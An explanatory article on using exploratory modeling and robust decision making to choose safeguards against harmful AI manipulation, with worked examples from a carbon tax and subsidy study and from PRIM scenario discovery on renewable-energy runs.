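# Exploratory modeling and robust decision making for AI influence risk

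## Why is AI influence hard to manage by forecasting?

Exploratory modeling is a way of using computer simulations when nobody knows which assumptions are right. Analysts run a model, often thousands of times, under different combinations of assumptions and study what each combination implies. Robust decision making (RDM), a procedure from the American policy research institute RAND, uses these runs to look for policies that perform acceptably in most of them and to describe the conditions in which those policies fail. Planners have used RDM on water supply and climate policy, among other problems. As with those problems, decision makers disagree on how much AI systems influence what people believe and do, and on how that influence works.

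The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that a provider, such as a company about to release a new chatbot in Europe, must always assess. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the provider has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is and decide whether that level of risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the assessment until the risk is acceptable.

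So the company has to estimate how its model will affect a whole society after millions of people have used it for months, which nobody has observed. It has experiments instead. Google DeepMind ran nine with more than 10,000 participants, and King (2026) warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behavior in the lab does "not necessarily predict real-world behaviors". Success at manipulating people in one domain, such as finance, did not even predict success in another.

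Waiting for better evidence also carries risks. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) argues that governments failed to regulate social media effectively before its harms reached scale, and that they could repeat the mistake with chatbots. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, recalls that outside researchers could see internal data only as long as the companies chose to allow it. A regulator who waits will therefore not necessarily get better evidence, because someone has to make it available.

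### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

People use these three words in different ways, which causes some of the disagreement. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats influence as the broadest term, covering coercion (threats and other incentives that a person cannot resist), exploitation (taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances) and persuasion (shaping a belief or action in a way that the person could in theory resist). Persuasion is divided into rational persuasion, which appeals to reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts. Deception, which plants false beliefs, is one form of manipulation, but a chatbot can also manipulate without deceiving, for instance by playing on a user's guilt.

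They give a more exact test for AI outputs. An output is manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change a user's behavior, beliefs or preferences, works by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the user's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making. An earlier definition they quote required the manipulator to act intentionally and covertly. Their test requires neither, so an assessor can apply it to a chatbot without first settling whether chatbots have intentions.

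Persuasion and manipulation are still hard to separate in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same conversation. A filter strict enough to stop most manipulation will probably also stop some good coaching, and people want persuasive help with studying or losing weight. Persuasion can also cause harm without being manipulative. For example, sound evidence might persuade someone to serve a child a nutritious meal that contains an allergen. A regulator who counts bad outcomes and one who counts manipulative conversations could therefore rank the same two safeguards in opposite orders, even if they agree on the facts.

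A safeguard is any measure by a developer, a platform or a government meant to reduce harmful AI influence. El-Sayed and colleagues discuss measures applied to the model itself: testing and monitoring it, prompting it away from manipulative text, training it on human feedback, and building classifiers that flag manipulation. A developer can also act on accounts, for example by verifying the identity of heavy users, capping their usage or suspending an account that runs a covert campaign. A social network can label AI-written posts, remove networks of fake accounts or slow the spread of their posts.

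These measures miss different cases. Limits on social network accounts may catch a propagandist who generates 50,000 messages, but they will miss a companion chatbot that manipulates its users one at a time, in private conversations the network has no access to. A safeguard on the model covers both cases, but only for that model, and a determined propagandist can switch to another one. The share of blocked use that moves to other models is called displacement, and there is little evidence for estimating it before a safeguard takes effect.

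### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where probabilities can be calculated, from uncertainty, where nobody can calculate them. A car insurer faces risk because, although it can't predict which of its customers will crash next year, it has records of many thousands of drivers, and its actuaries, shareholders and regulator can all work from roughly the same probabilities.

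*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 RAND study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, what probabilities to give its key inputs, or how to value the outcomes. By this definition, a decision can be deeply uncertain even when every expert feels quite sure, if they disagree with each other.

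Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI systems can persuade people but thinks that turning this ability into real-world influence may be harder. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, thinks AI is reasonably likely to far exceed the best human manipulators in the near future, and wants significantly more done about it now. They also use the word "persuasion" differently, since Simon reserves it for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject.

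An example with invented numbers shows how widely a forecast can vary. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, and an analyst wants to estimate how many of them will durably change their minds on some question because of a manipulative use of AI. The simplest model multiplies the population by three fractions: reach (the share of people exposed), effect (the share of those exposed who change their minds) and persistence (the share of changes that last). If reach could be from 1% to 40%, effect from 0.5% to 10%, and persistence from 10% to 100%, the model gives 250 people with every factor at its lowest value and 2 million with every factor at its highest.

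If a forecaster takes the middle of each range, the estimate depends on which kind of midpoint they use. Ordinary midpoints give about 296,000 people, while geometric midpoints, the natural choice when thinking in multiples, give about 22,000. The ranges provide no reason to prefer either, so the headline figure changes by a factor of 13 depending on a choice that most readers of the forecast would never notice.

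This also assumes that multiplying is the right way to combine the inputs. But people talk to each other, so one changed mind may change others. Rival campaigns may cancel each other out, or the public may grow suspicious of everything it reads. Leaving out such a reaction can make a forecast wrong even when its other inputs are reasonable. Most of the studies that projected passenger numbers for the Channel Tunnel ignored competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry operators would make in response. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried less traffic than they had projected.

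Regulators and companies still use forecasting. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a taskforce of companies that signed the EU code considered pooling their estimates of when AI systems might reach more dangerous levels of capability. Pooling may well improve the estimated dates, but it helps much less in predicting what a capable manipulator would then do to a population, and the choice of safeguards depends on that as well.

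### Models that predict and models that explore

Building a model with more realistic voters, social networks and chatbots would probably disappoint. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, RAND researcher Steven Bankes (1992) explains why through the fictional story of a combat simulation that the US Joint Chiefs commission to guide their weapons purchases. The best experts and programmers include every factor that might influence a battle. The program grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so its operators can run only a few cases. When critics find unrealistic outputs, the programmers add more detail. Eventually the project becomes too unwieldy to continue, and work begins on a replacement.

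Bankes argues that some models are unreliable for prediction because they can't be checked against experiments, not because they are large. Digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions are also enormous programs, but they work very well because engineers can test their predictions. Nobody can run World War III several times to test a model of it, or rerun a national election with and without chatbots. Researchers can test parts of a model of AI influence, such as the effect of a single conversation, and this narrows the uncertainty. But Bankes argues that partial checks like these still leave a model unfit for detailed prediction, and that adding detail gives only an illusion of realism.

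In RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Bankes divided the uses of models into two classes. A consolidative model combines the known facts into a single package and, once validated, can stand in for the real system, so its outputs can be used as predictions. An exploratory model maps assumptions to their consequences without privileging any set of assumptions. Each run supports only a conditional statement, which Bankes phrased in 1992 as "if we assume X, then Y follows computationally".

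Each run yields only a conditional statement, but some conclusions hold in every run. Suppose that in the invented country, a safeguard blocks 80% of manipulative use of one model, but 90% of the blocked use moves to equally manipulative models. The safeguard then removes only 8% of the problem, whether the problem amounts to 250 people or 2 million. Anyone who accepts the 80% and 90% figures can therefore see that the safeguard is weak without forecasting how persuasive AI is. Bankes similarly describes the aim of exploration as finding conclusions that are safe to draw despite imperfect knowledge.

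RAND's *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) argues that exploratory modeling requires validating the research strategy rather than the model. That strategy includes which models to explore and how to sample cases from them. An analyst who left displacement out of the model above would get a clean but misleading result, however many runs they made.

### The Falklands challenge

The distinction came out of a long argument at RAND. In the early 1980s the institute was investing heavily in computer simulations of combat, meant to inform decisions about weapons and strategy. Everybody knew the simulations were imperfect, but they disagreed about whether they were still useful.

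In early April 1982, Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands, and within days a British task force set sail for the South Atlantic. Both sides' forces were public knowledge, and the long voyage left time for analysis, so the skeptics at RAND saw a fair test and challenged the modelers to predict how the war would go. The modelers declined, saying their models existed to provide "insight", not predictions. The skeptics reasonably wondered how useful insight could be if it came from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

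Without a method for getting from model runs to decisions, this answer was more or less an evasion. RDM proponents later replied that the skeptics had asked the wrong question. A British commander in April 1982 needed to know which forces to bring and how to use them. The British won, but they lost a ship to an unexpectedly effective anti-ship missile attack. A model could have been useful without predicting that attack if its users had run the British plan under a wide range of assumptions about missile performance and seen which assumptions made the plan fail.

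The US Army later simulated the war, and CAA's *The Falklands Wargame* reports results "reasonably comparable with history". This is weak evidence that the modelers could have met the challenge, since the Army's analysts knew how the war had ended and had to develop the naval part of their model as they went. Doubts inside RAND also lasted. Davis and Blumenthal write in *The Base of Sand Problem* that they separately concluded that the Defense Department's whole approach to combat models was "fatally flawed", and in early 1990 they sent a draft saying so to senior officials.

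### Testing decisions before agreeing on assumptions

Conventional policy analysis first seeks agreement on how likely different futures are, then uses those likelihoods to rank the options. Writers on deep uncertainty call this "agree-on-assumptions" or "predict-then-act". It works well for a car insurer. But when the parties can't agree on the assumptions, they never properly compare the options, and anyone who dislikes a policy can attack the forecast behind it instead of the policy itself. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that prediction-based advice can often undermine trust when people disagree this way.

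The alternative, "agree-on-decisions", reverses the order. Analysts begin with the policies that people are proposing. They test each policy in many futures, where a future is one complete set of values for everything the decision maker doesn't control. They look for the conditions in which the policy fails. The parties argue only afterward about how plausible those conditions are and whether changing the policy would remove the weakness.

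Under the conventional order, Simon and Linch would have to settle the odds of superhuman persuasion before discussing any safeguard, which could take a long time. Suppose an analyst instead tests a strict filter on one company's model, across futures that include both of their expectations, and finds that the filter misses its target mainly where displacement is high. Simon and Linch can then look into the narrower question of displacement while still disagreeing about superhuman persuasion. A regulator could study that question by watching where users go after a filter is introduced.

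A serious objection, familiar from climate policy, is that if experts refuse to state probabilities, less informed people will supply their own. I don't think robust decision making (RDM) fully avoids this problem, because choosing between two policies that fail in different futures eventually requires a view about which of those futures deserves more weight. But that judgment comes late in the analysis and concerns a few conditions that are known to matter for the choice. Some RDM studies also compare policies under several rival sets of probabilities. RDM takes a lot of work, though, and it adds little to an ordinary forecast when the uncertainties are well understood or there are few options to choose from.

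Several methods follow this general approach:

- Robust decision making stress-tests proposed policies across many futures, finds where they fail and revises them.
- Multi-objective robust decision making adds a computer search for new policies that strike different balances between competing goals.
- Dynamic adaptive policy pathways maps out sequences of actions, with the points at which a plan stops meeting its goals and another has to take over.
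- Info-gap theory starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before a policy falls below a minimum standard.

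## How does a robust decision making study proceed?

Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, divides an RDM study into five steps:

1. Frame the decision. The parties say what they want to achieve, which policies they want to test and what they are unsure about.
2. Run each policy in every future. Analysts simulate the combinations and keep the results in a database.
3. Find vulnerabilities. With the help of a search algorithm, they look for the conditions in which a policy misses its goals.
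4. Display tradeoffs. They show where each policy does better than the others, and what someone would have to believe about the future to prefer it.
5. Design better policies and repeat.

Suppose the first round finds that a filter on one company's chatbot misses its target whenever displacement is above 50%. The regulator might then propose a filter that extends to rival models once displacement passes a certain level. The analysts run this new policy in the old futures, but they also need new futures in which the rival companies delay or refuse, because the new policy depends on their cooperation and the original didn't. The second round may well find a weakness that the first policy didn't have.

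The starting policies don't have to be good ones. Analysts can take them from a public debate, pick a few simple policies that differ widely, or use a computer to find the best policy for one expected future and then test that policy in the others.

### The XLRM table

For the framing step, RAND analysts sort everything the parties bring up into four groups, known by the letters XLRM:

| | What it contains | Chatbot filter | Climate policy |
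|---|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertain factors, which the decision maker doesn't control | Reach, effect, persistence, displacement | Future cost of clean energy, damage from warming |
| L | Levers, the actions that make up a policy | How strict the filter is, which models it covers | Carbon tax, technology subsidy |
| R | Relationships that connect X and L to the outcomes, usually a simulation model | How exposure leads to changed minds | How firms choose their energy technology |
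| M | Measures of performance | People durably manipulated, useful answers blocked | Economic output, emissions |

A factor's category depends on who is deciding. A single company can't control which other models its users move to, so it puts displacement under X. A government that can impose the same filter on every model sold in the country controls part of displacement through its levers.

Some uncertain factors also respond to the policy. *Multichoice Modeling* (2026), which proposes a way to explore many possible choices together with the uncertainties, treats uncertainty as something choices can influence. For example, a strict filter probably drives away more users than a mild one. If an analyst draws displacement from the same range for both, the strict filter will look better than it should. The analyst can fix this by including the users' reaction in the model, under R, and treating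 the strength of that reaction as the uncertain factor.

People who disagree about values can each add their own measure under M, and the analysts can report all of the measures from the same runs. For example, one regulator might count harmful outcomes while another counts manipulative conversations. The parties also have to choose between absolute measures, such as whether a policy meets a legal standard, and relative measures, which compare a policy with the others. RDM studies often use a relative measure called regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best available policy in the same future.

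### Choosing which futures to run

Once analysts have a range for each uncertain factor, they must choose which combinations to run, because they can rarely run them all. Five values for each of 15 factors make about 30 billion futures, and testing a single policy in all of them would take almost a thousand years at one second per run.

Drawing values at random is easy, but random draws bunch together. If an analyst cuts the range for reach into 16 equal slices and draws 16 values at random, almost six of the slices will on average contain no value at all. Latin hypercube sampling avoids these gaps. McKay, Beckman and Conover (2000), in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*, a paper first published in 1979, give the procedure for a sample of N futures:

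- Cut the range of every factor into N slices of equal probability. If the analyst has no reason to favor any part of the range, these are slices of equal width.
- Draw one value at random from each slice.
- Shuffle the values of each factor and match them up at random, so that each future gets one value of every factor.

With two factors and four futures, this is like placing four rooks on a four-by-four chessboard so that no two share a row or a column. Each slice of each factor's range contains exactly one future.

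Latin hypercube sampling is useful because analysts seldom know in advance which factors will matter. Suppose displacement turns out to account for almost all the variation in outcomes. A Latin hypercube sample of 1,000 futures contains 1,000 different values of displacement, spread evenly across its range, while a grid of 1,000 futures made from ten values of each of three factors contains only ten.

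McKay and his co-authors, who worked on reactor safety, tested the method on a program that simulates the pressure in a water-filled pipe during the first 20 milliseconds after it bursts. The program had four uncertain inputs, including the roughness of the pipe. They estimated the average pressure from 16 runs, repeated this 50 times with each sampling method, and compared how much the estimates varied. The estimates from Latin hypercube samples varied about a quarter as much as those from random draws. Random sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so random draws would have needed about 256 runs to do as well.

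McKay and colleagues also proved that their method estimates an average better than random draws do, provided that the output only rises or only falls as each input increases. A model of AI influence could easily violate this condition. For example, more exposure to persuasive chatbots might change more minds at first, but fewer once the public grows suspicious. The proof would then not apply, although the sample would still cover each factor evenly.

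A sample can also cover each factor's range evenly without covering combinations of factors evenly. If a policy fails only when three factors are all in the top tenth of their ranges, a sample of 1,000 futures will contain about one such case, which the analyst could easily dismiss as a fluke. Finding such cases may require a deliberate search.

### Carrots and sticks

Robalino and Lempert (2000) used a search of this kind twice in an early RDM study, *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, once to build the study's futures and once to challenge its conclusion. They asked whether governments that tax carbon (the stick) should also subsidize low-emission technology (the carrot).

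According to economic theory, a tax alone is the cheapest way to cut emissions if markets work well. If a technology is unprofitable even when polluters bear the full cost of their emissions, a subsidy only gets people to buy something inefficient. But a firm that installs solar panels early helps make them cheaper for later buyers, and other firms learn from its experience. Nobody pays the firm for these benefits, so too few firms go first. Economists call this a coordination failure. People disagreed about how large it was, mainly because they had very different expectations of the new technologies.

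Robalino and Lempert built an agent-based model, a simulation of many separate decision makers who affect one another. Each agent is a producer that needs energy and chooses among a high-emission technology such as coal, a medium-emission one such as natural gas, and a low-emission one such as solar or new nuclear power. In simplified form, the agent picks the technology with the highest value of

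performance^α × cost^(α − 1) − λ × (variance of performance + variance of cost)

Performance and cost are the agent's own estimates, and the variances measure how unsure it is of them. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and agents with a high α care more about performance than about cost. The number λ measures aversion to risk. Both α and λ differ from agent to agent, and this spread of preferences is called heterogeneity.

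Agents improve their estimates by asking a random sample of other agents how a technology worked for them. They give less weight to reports from agents unlike themselves. The cost of a technology falls as more agents adopt it, in proportion to N^(−β), where N is the cumulative number of units adopted. If β is 0.2, each doubling of N cuts the cost by about 13%. Early adoption therefore leads to more adoption, but a few bad early experiences can delay a good technology for years. Economic growth in the model slows when energy becomes more expensive, the government spends more on subsidies, or climate damage increases.

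The model had more than 40 parameters, of which the authors varied about 15. They took plausible ranges from published research where they could, and kept only combinations of values that reproduced the energy market and emissions of 1995. They also required that no technology go from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years, since even 20 years would have been faster than any energy technology had spread before. To find combinations that passed, they used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly keeps the best candidates and mixes and slightly alters their values. It produced 1,611 futures.

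All 1,611 fitted the available data, but their annual emissions over the following century ranged from about 1 billion to more than 30 billion tons. The authors argue that a more detailed model wouldn't narrow this range, because even a perfect model of the past would have to allow for many possible futures. Matching history did rule out some futures, such as those that combined very fast learning among agents with very steep falls in cost.

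They compared three policies, each with rules for adjusting to events:

- Taxes only: a tax of $100 per ton of carbon that rises by 5% a year. The government adjusts it if it costs more than the damage from the emissions, and returns it to $100 if the world economy stops growing.
- Subsidies only: a subsidy of 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ends permanently when that technology passes half of the market, or if its share hasn't reached 20% after 15 years.
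- Combined: both the tax and the subsidy.

Even three policies were too many to compare across every combination of 15 factors, mainly because the results would have been too hard to interpret. Robalino and Lempert therefore used the 1,611 futures to estimate which inputs most affected whether low-emission technology would hold more than a fifth of the market in 2045. They chose four: how fast the technology's cost falls with use, how many others each agent consults, how averse agents are to risk, and how much their preferences differ. They added climate damage as a fifth factor and ran the policies on a grid of values for these five, with the rest fixed at their averages. In each case they calculated regret in terms of world economic output from 1995 to 2045.

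Subsidies alone were never a good response. Taxes alone did best only where coordination failures and climate damage were both small, and combining the two did best otherwise. When climate damage, learning and falls in cost were all moderate, taxes alone did best if all agents had the same preferences, but the combination quickly did better as preferences became more varied. This is because a subsidy persuades the agents who already like the new technology to buy it, and everyone else then benefits from their experience, whereas a tax raises costs for all agents, whether or not they like the technology.

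Risk aversion had a less obvious effect. The combination did well when agents were nearly indifferent to risk or very averse to it, while the tax did better at intermediate levels. Agents who don't mind risk will adopt the technology anyway, so a subsidy speeds adoption at little cost. A few bad reports may put off very cautious agents for a long time. In that case the subsidy costs more, but it can be what gets adoption started.

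Lempert later pointed out that where taxes alone are better, the combination is only slightly worse, but where the combination is better, taxes alone are often much worse. The combination is therefore the safer choice for someone who doesn't know which case applies.

For the tradeoff step, the study calculated how likely it would have to be that coordination failures matter before someone should prefer the combination, rather than estimating how likely it actually is. The threshold was odds of about one to two, or a probability of roughly a third. Someone who thinks the subsidies are probably unnecessary could therefore still have reason to support them as a hedge.

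### Searching for counterexamples

So far the conclusion rested on five factors, with the others held at their averages. To test it, Robalino and Lempert ran another genetic algorithm over the full ranges, this time looking for futures in which taxes alone beat the combination. The search examined about 5,000 points.

In Lempert's 2019 account, the search ran for most of the time it took to write the paper and found no plausible counterexamples, but the original paper reports a few exceptions. Taxes alone did better where agents learned nothing from each other, where they learned little and had identical preferences, and where energy costs had no effect on economic growth. The cases with little or no learning fit the original conclusion, since coordination failures are small there. The energy cost case is new but makes sense, because a carbon tax that costs the economy nothing leaves little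 for a subsidy to improve. An analyst who looked only at the five-factor grid wouldn't have found it.

At some other points, usually where agents could switch technologies cheaply, the results varied too much by chance for the authors to tell which policy was better. They also acknowledge that the search "cannot guarantee the absence" of further counterexamples. Still, 5,000 attempts to disprove a conclusion are much better evidence than a few scenarios an analyst picked to illustrate it.

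Lempert's account differs from the original in other ways too. It describes 30 uncertain inputs, a fourth policy of doing nothing, and futures that all reproduce the history from 1950 to 2000. In this account, every policy is run in all 1,611 futures, whose emissions by mid-century differ by up to a factor of ten. Lempert also draws on a 2002 paper, which may explain some of the differences. The main result is the same in Lempert's account and the original.

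Scimex's *‘Carrots’ can’t save the climate* reports on a simulation of the United States, using a different model, in which subsidies came first and a carbon price followed in 2035 or 2045. As Robalino and Lempert had found, subsidies alone weren't enough for deep cuts by 2050. But the carbon price needed later was at least as high as it would have been without the early subsidies. That counts somewhat against the hope that subsidies make later cuts cheaper, although the simulation doesn't test a policy that starts both at once.

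### Choices left to judgment

The computer could run the policies and search for exceptions, but Robalino and Lempert had to choose its inputs, and several of their choices could have changed the answer.

The most revealing modeling choice is how to calculate climate damage. Damage depended on each year's emissions in an earlier version of the model, but in the published version it depends on the carbon dioxide accumulated in the atmosphere. According to a footnote, the earlier version was less favorable to the combination. Sampling within one version could not have shown this, because the two versions differ in the relationships (R), not in the values of the uncertain factors (X).

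They also set the tax and the subsidy at the levels that worked best in a single average future. Their preliminary checks suggested that this made little difference, but they didn't redesign the subsidy for the futures in which it lost, which would have been the last of the five steps. They measured output only up to 2045, which leaves out any damage that today's emissions do after that date.

Even the odds of one to two depend on a judgment. To calculate them, the authors combined the four economic factors into one index with six levels, from a world with almost no coordination failures to one with severe ones. They gave the mildest level some probability and divided the remainder equally among the other five. Someone who thought the failures were real but usually slight would have weighted the levels differently and might have needed better odds to support a subsidy.

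The authors acknowledge that some of their inputs have little connection to real data. They could compare their cost reductions with actual technologies. A subsidy was justified even if costs fell by only about 7% with each doubling of use, provided that agents were varied and cautious, whereas the estimate they cite for natural gas turbines implies a fall of about 34%. They had no similar comparison for how agents learn from each other. Agents in the model consult a random sample of the economy, while real firms consult suppliers and competitors they know, and the authors call their version "almost certainly a poor representation" of those networks. The study therefore gives a reason to include some subsidy in climate policy, but it can't be used to decide how much a government should spend.

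### Software

Analysts can run such a study with the EMA Workbench (2026), an open-source Python package, instead of building their own tools. Version 3.0 came out in March. The user specifies the uncertain factors, the levers and the outcomes, and the package draws the sample, runs the model and stores the results. According to EMA Workbench's *A High Level Overview*, it can control models built in other programs, including Excel and NetLogo, a popular tool for agent-based models. It can also split the runs among many processors.

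Speed is no longer much of an obstacle for simple models. EMA Workbench's *Changelog* reports about 40,000 runs per second for a very simple model, so an analyst could compute reach times effect times persistence for a million futures in under half a minute. Version 3.0 added support for multiple random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a simulation's chance events. This matters for agent-based models, where the same policy in the same future can succeed or fail depending on which agents happen to meet.

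A detailed agent-based model may be too slow to run thousands of times, so analysts can use a limited number of runs to train a surrogate, a fast statistical model that approximates the slow one. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) sets out a procedure for training a surrogate and finding which inputs drive the results. A surrogate can miss a narrow region of failure if none of its training runs fell there, so important findings are worth checking in the original model.

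Other developers are trying to make simulations easier for decision makers to explore directly. *WhatIf* (2026) presents an interactive tool for policy planners in which language models play the simulated people. According to the paper, experts often didn't adopt earlier decision-support tools because the tools didn't match how the experts reasoned.

Even with better software, the analyst still has to use judgment. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* works through an energy example with 882 runs, 89 of which are cases of interest. The program produces a series of candidate descriptions of the conditions behind those 89 cases, some simple and some more exact. The analyst picks one, then removes a condition that could easily have arisen by chance.

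## How does scenario discovery find the conditions in which a policy fails?

The 882 runs in that example test a proposal to get 25% of American electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert used these runs in 2010 to demonstrate scenario discovery, the search for a short description of the conditions in which a policy fails. The 89 cases of interest are the runs in which the policy failed by becoming unacceptably expensive.

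Each run has its own values for nine uncertain factors, such as the cost of producing biofuel. The 89 failures therefore fill a table of about 800 numbers, which is too many for a legislator to read. Scenario discovery searches for conditions that most of the failures share and most of the other runs lack.

Scenario planners traditionally pick a few large trends and build their futures around them. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, argue that this can discard interesting combinations of factors before anyone has seen their outcomes. In scenario discovery, analysts first run all the sampled combinations, and drop a factor only if it turns out to make little difference.

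Analysts can also look for the conditions in which a policy succeeds. *Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (Lempert, 2021) describes a test that looked for the conditions in which a transport plan for Sacramento met all its goals. Those conditions concerned the fuel efficiency of cars and how strongly people's driving responds to the cost of driving and to economic growth.

### Peeling away the successes

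Most analysts use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM describes the failures with a box, meaning a range of values for each of a few factors. If there are only two factors, the box is a rectangle on a chart. The procedure has six steps:

1. Label each run 1 if the policy failed and 0 if it succeeded.
2. Start with a box around all the runs.
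3. List the slices that could come off the box. A numerical factor offers two, the runs with its lowest values and the runs with its highest. A categorical factor offers one slice for each category.
4. Remove the slice that most improves a chosen score, called the objective.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the box reaches a minimum size.
6. Choose one box from the resulting sequence.

Many versions also include a pasting stage, which adds slices back to a box as long as this doesn't lower its share of failures.

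PRIM is "patient" because each cut is small, typically 5% or 10% of the runs still in the box. At 5%, it takes about 14 cuts to remove half of the runs, so one bad cut has a limited effect. But according to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), very small cuts can lead PRIM to trim the ends of a factor's range when the box should have included the whole range.

### Which slice to remove

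Since failures count as 1 and successes as 0, the mean label in a box is simply the share of its runs that failed. The simplest objective is to make this mean as high as possible after the cut. If B is the current box and b is a slice, PRIM removes the slice with the highest value of

mean(B − b)

This works well when every factor is numerical, because the slices are then all about the same size. But a category can contain a large part of the data. Suppose a box holds 100 runs, 30 of them failures, and one factor records whether rival companies copy a safeguard, delay or refuse. They copy it in 40 runs, 6 of which are failures. Removing the "copy" category leaves 24 failures in 60 runs, a mean of 0.40. Removing a thin slice of 5 successes along some numerical factor leaves 30 failures in 95 runs, a mean of about 0.32. Removing the category therefore scores higher on the simplest objective,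 even though it discards a fifth of the failures and removing the thin slice discards none.

Friedman and Fisher also suggested a more lenient objective, which divides the gain in the mean by the number of runs removed. With n for the number of runs in a box, it is

[mean(B − b) − mean(B)] / [n(B) − n(B − b)]

The category now scores 0.10/40, or 0.0025, and the thin slice scores about 0.016/5, or 0.0032, so PRIM removes the thin slice. It can still remove the category later.

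Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen compared the two objectives on three sets of runs. On the renewable-energy data, where all nine factors are numerical, the boxes were identical until they contained nothing but failures. The second set included integer factors, and the objectives again gave similar results. The third set had 20,000 runs of a model of the European energy system, with 46 factors of mixed types. On this set, the simplest objective mostly cut away whole categories, while the lenient one found boxes that captured more of the failures with fewer successes mixed in. An even more lenient version, which also multiplies the score by the number of runs left in the box, did about equally well.

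According to its documentation, EMA Workbench's *prim* uses the gain per run removed as its objective. Researchers have proposed many other improvements to scenario discovery, but few have caught on. In *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) say they think this objective caught on because it became the default in the most widely used software.

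### Coverage, density and interpretability

To choose a box from the sequence, analysts mainly compare two ratios:

coverage = failures in the box / all failures

density = failures in the box / all runs in the box

A regulator who wants to know about most of the ways a policy can fail needs high coverage. Density matters more to someone who uses the box as a warning and wants few false alarms. Cutting a slice from the box never raises coverage and usually lowers it, so analysts generally have to give up some coverage to gain density.

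They also want a box that people can understand. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, expresses this as

interpretability = f(number of boxes, number of restricted factors)

where f can be any function that falls as either number rises. There is no agreed choice of f, so most PRIM users just count the restricted factors. Ter Horst and colleagues cite advice from the scenario planner Peter Schwartz to use no more than three or four boxes, each with two or three factors. Counting factors is a crude measure, since a box with three obscure technical parameters may be harder to explain than one with four familiar prices.

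### A box in the renewable-energy data

In an EMA Workbench rerun of PRIM on Bryant and Lempert's data, the last box restricted six factors and contained 45 runs, all of them failures. Its density was 100%, but its coverage was only 51%. An earlier box restricted four factors and contained 87 runs, of which 67 were failures. The rerun used this earlier box because Bryant and Lempert had chosen the corresponding one in their own analysis.

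Any search through this many possible boxes will pick up some restrictions by chance. Analysts check for these with a quasi-p-value for each restriction and a resampling test.

To calculate a quasi-p-value, the analyst removes one restriction and looks at the larger box that results. One of the four restrictions in the renewable-energy box excluded futures with very low biofuel production costs. Without it, the box has 95 runs and 68 failures, a failure rate of about 72%. If biofuel costs made no difference, the 87 runs that satisfy the restriction should fail at about the same rate, which would give 62 failures. They actually contain 67. The quasi-p-value is the probability of a result at least that high by chance:

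quasi-p = P(X ≥ 67), where X follows a binomial distribution with 87 trials and success probability 68/95

This comes to about 0.16, which is weak evidence that the restriction belongs in the box. The other three restrictions have quasi-p-values below 0.00001.

Quasi-p-values aren't true p-values, because PRIM chooses the box's limits to capture failures and the test then uses the same runs. A low quasi-p-value therefore exaggerates the evidence for a restriction. A high one is more informative, since the restriction looks weak even though the test is biased in its favor.

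The resampling test checks whether PRIM would pick the same factors from different data. Kwakkel's *Source code for emat.workbench.analysis.prim* implements the test by drawing a random half of the runs and applying PRIM to them from the beginning. It then finds the new box closest to the original in coverage and the one closest in density, and records which factors they restrict. By default it does this ten times. In the renewable-energy data, the three strong factors appeared every time, biofuel cost nine times out of ten, and no other factor more than twice.

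The two tests disagree about biofuel cost. One plausible explanation is that it has a real but small effect, which PRIM keeps finding even though it barely changes the box. Dropping the restriction adds only eight runs, one failure and seven successes. The rerun dropped it, and the final box had a coverage of 76% (68 of 89 failures) and a density of 72% (68 of 95 runs). It contains the futures that meet these conditions:

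- The supply of low-cost biomass, the plant material used for fuel, is below about 756 million tons. The tested range was 450 to 1,000 million.
- The backstop price of biomass, roughly what more of it costs once the cheap supply runs out, is at least $150 a ton. The tested range was $90 to $200.
- Demand for transport fuel responds weakly to its price, so that a 10% price increase reduces demand by about 4% at most. The tested range was 2% to 8%.

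The combination makes economic sense because producers have to buy expensive biomass to meet the target, and drivers don't cut their fuel use enough to make the target much easier to reach.

Only about 10% of all runs fail, and fewer than 3% of those outside the box. The 72% density is the share of sampled futures inside the box in which the policy fails, and the analysts spread their samples evenly over ranges they had chosen. It is therefore not the probability that the policy will fail under these conditions. If they had tested biomass prices up to $300, the density would probably have been different.

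A policy can also fail in several unrelated ways, so analysts usually look for a second box. They normally delete the runs in the first box and run PRIM again on the rest. In 2016, Guivarch and colleagues instead proposed keeping those runs but relabeling them as successes, which makes the second box less likely to overlap the first.

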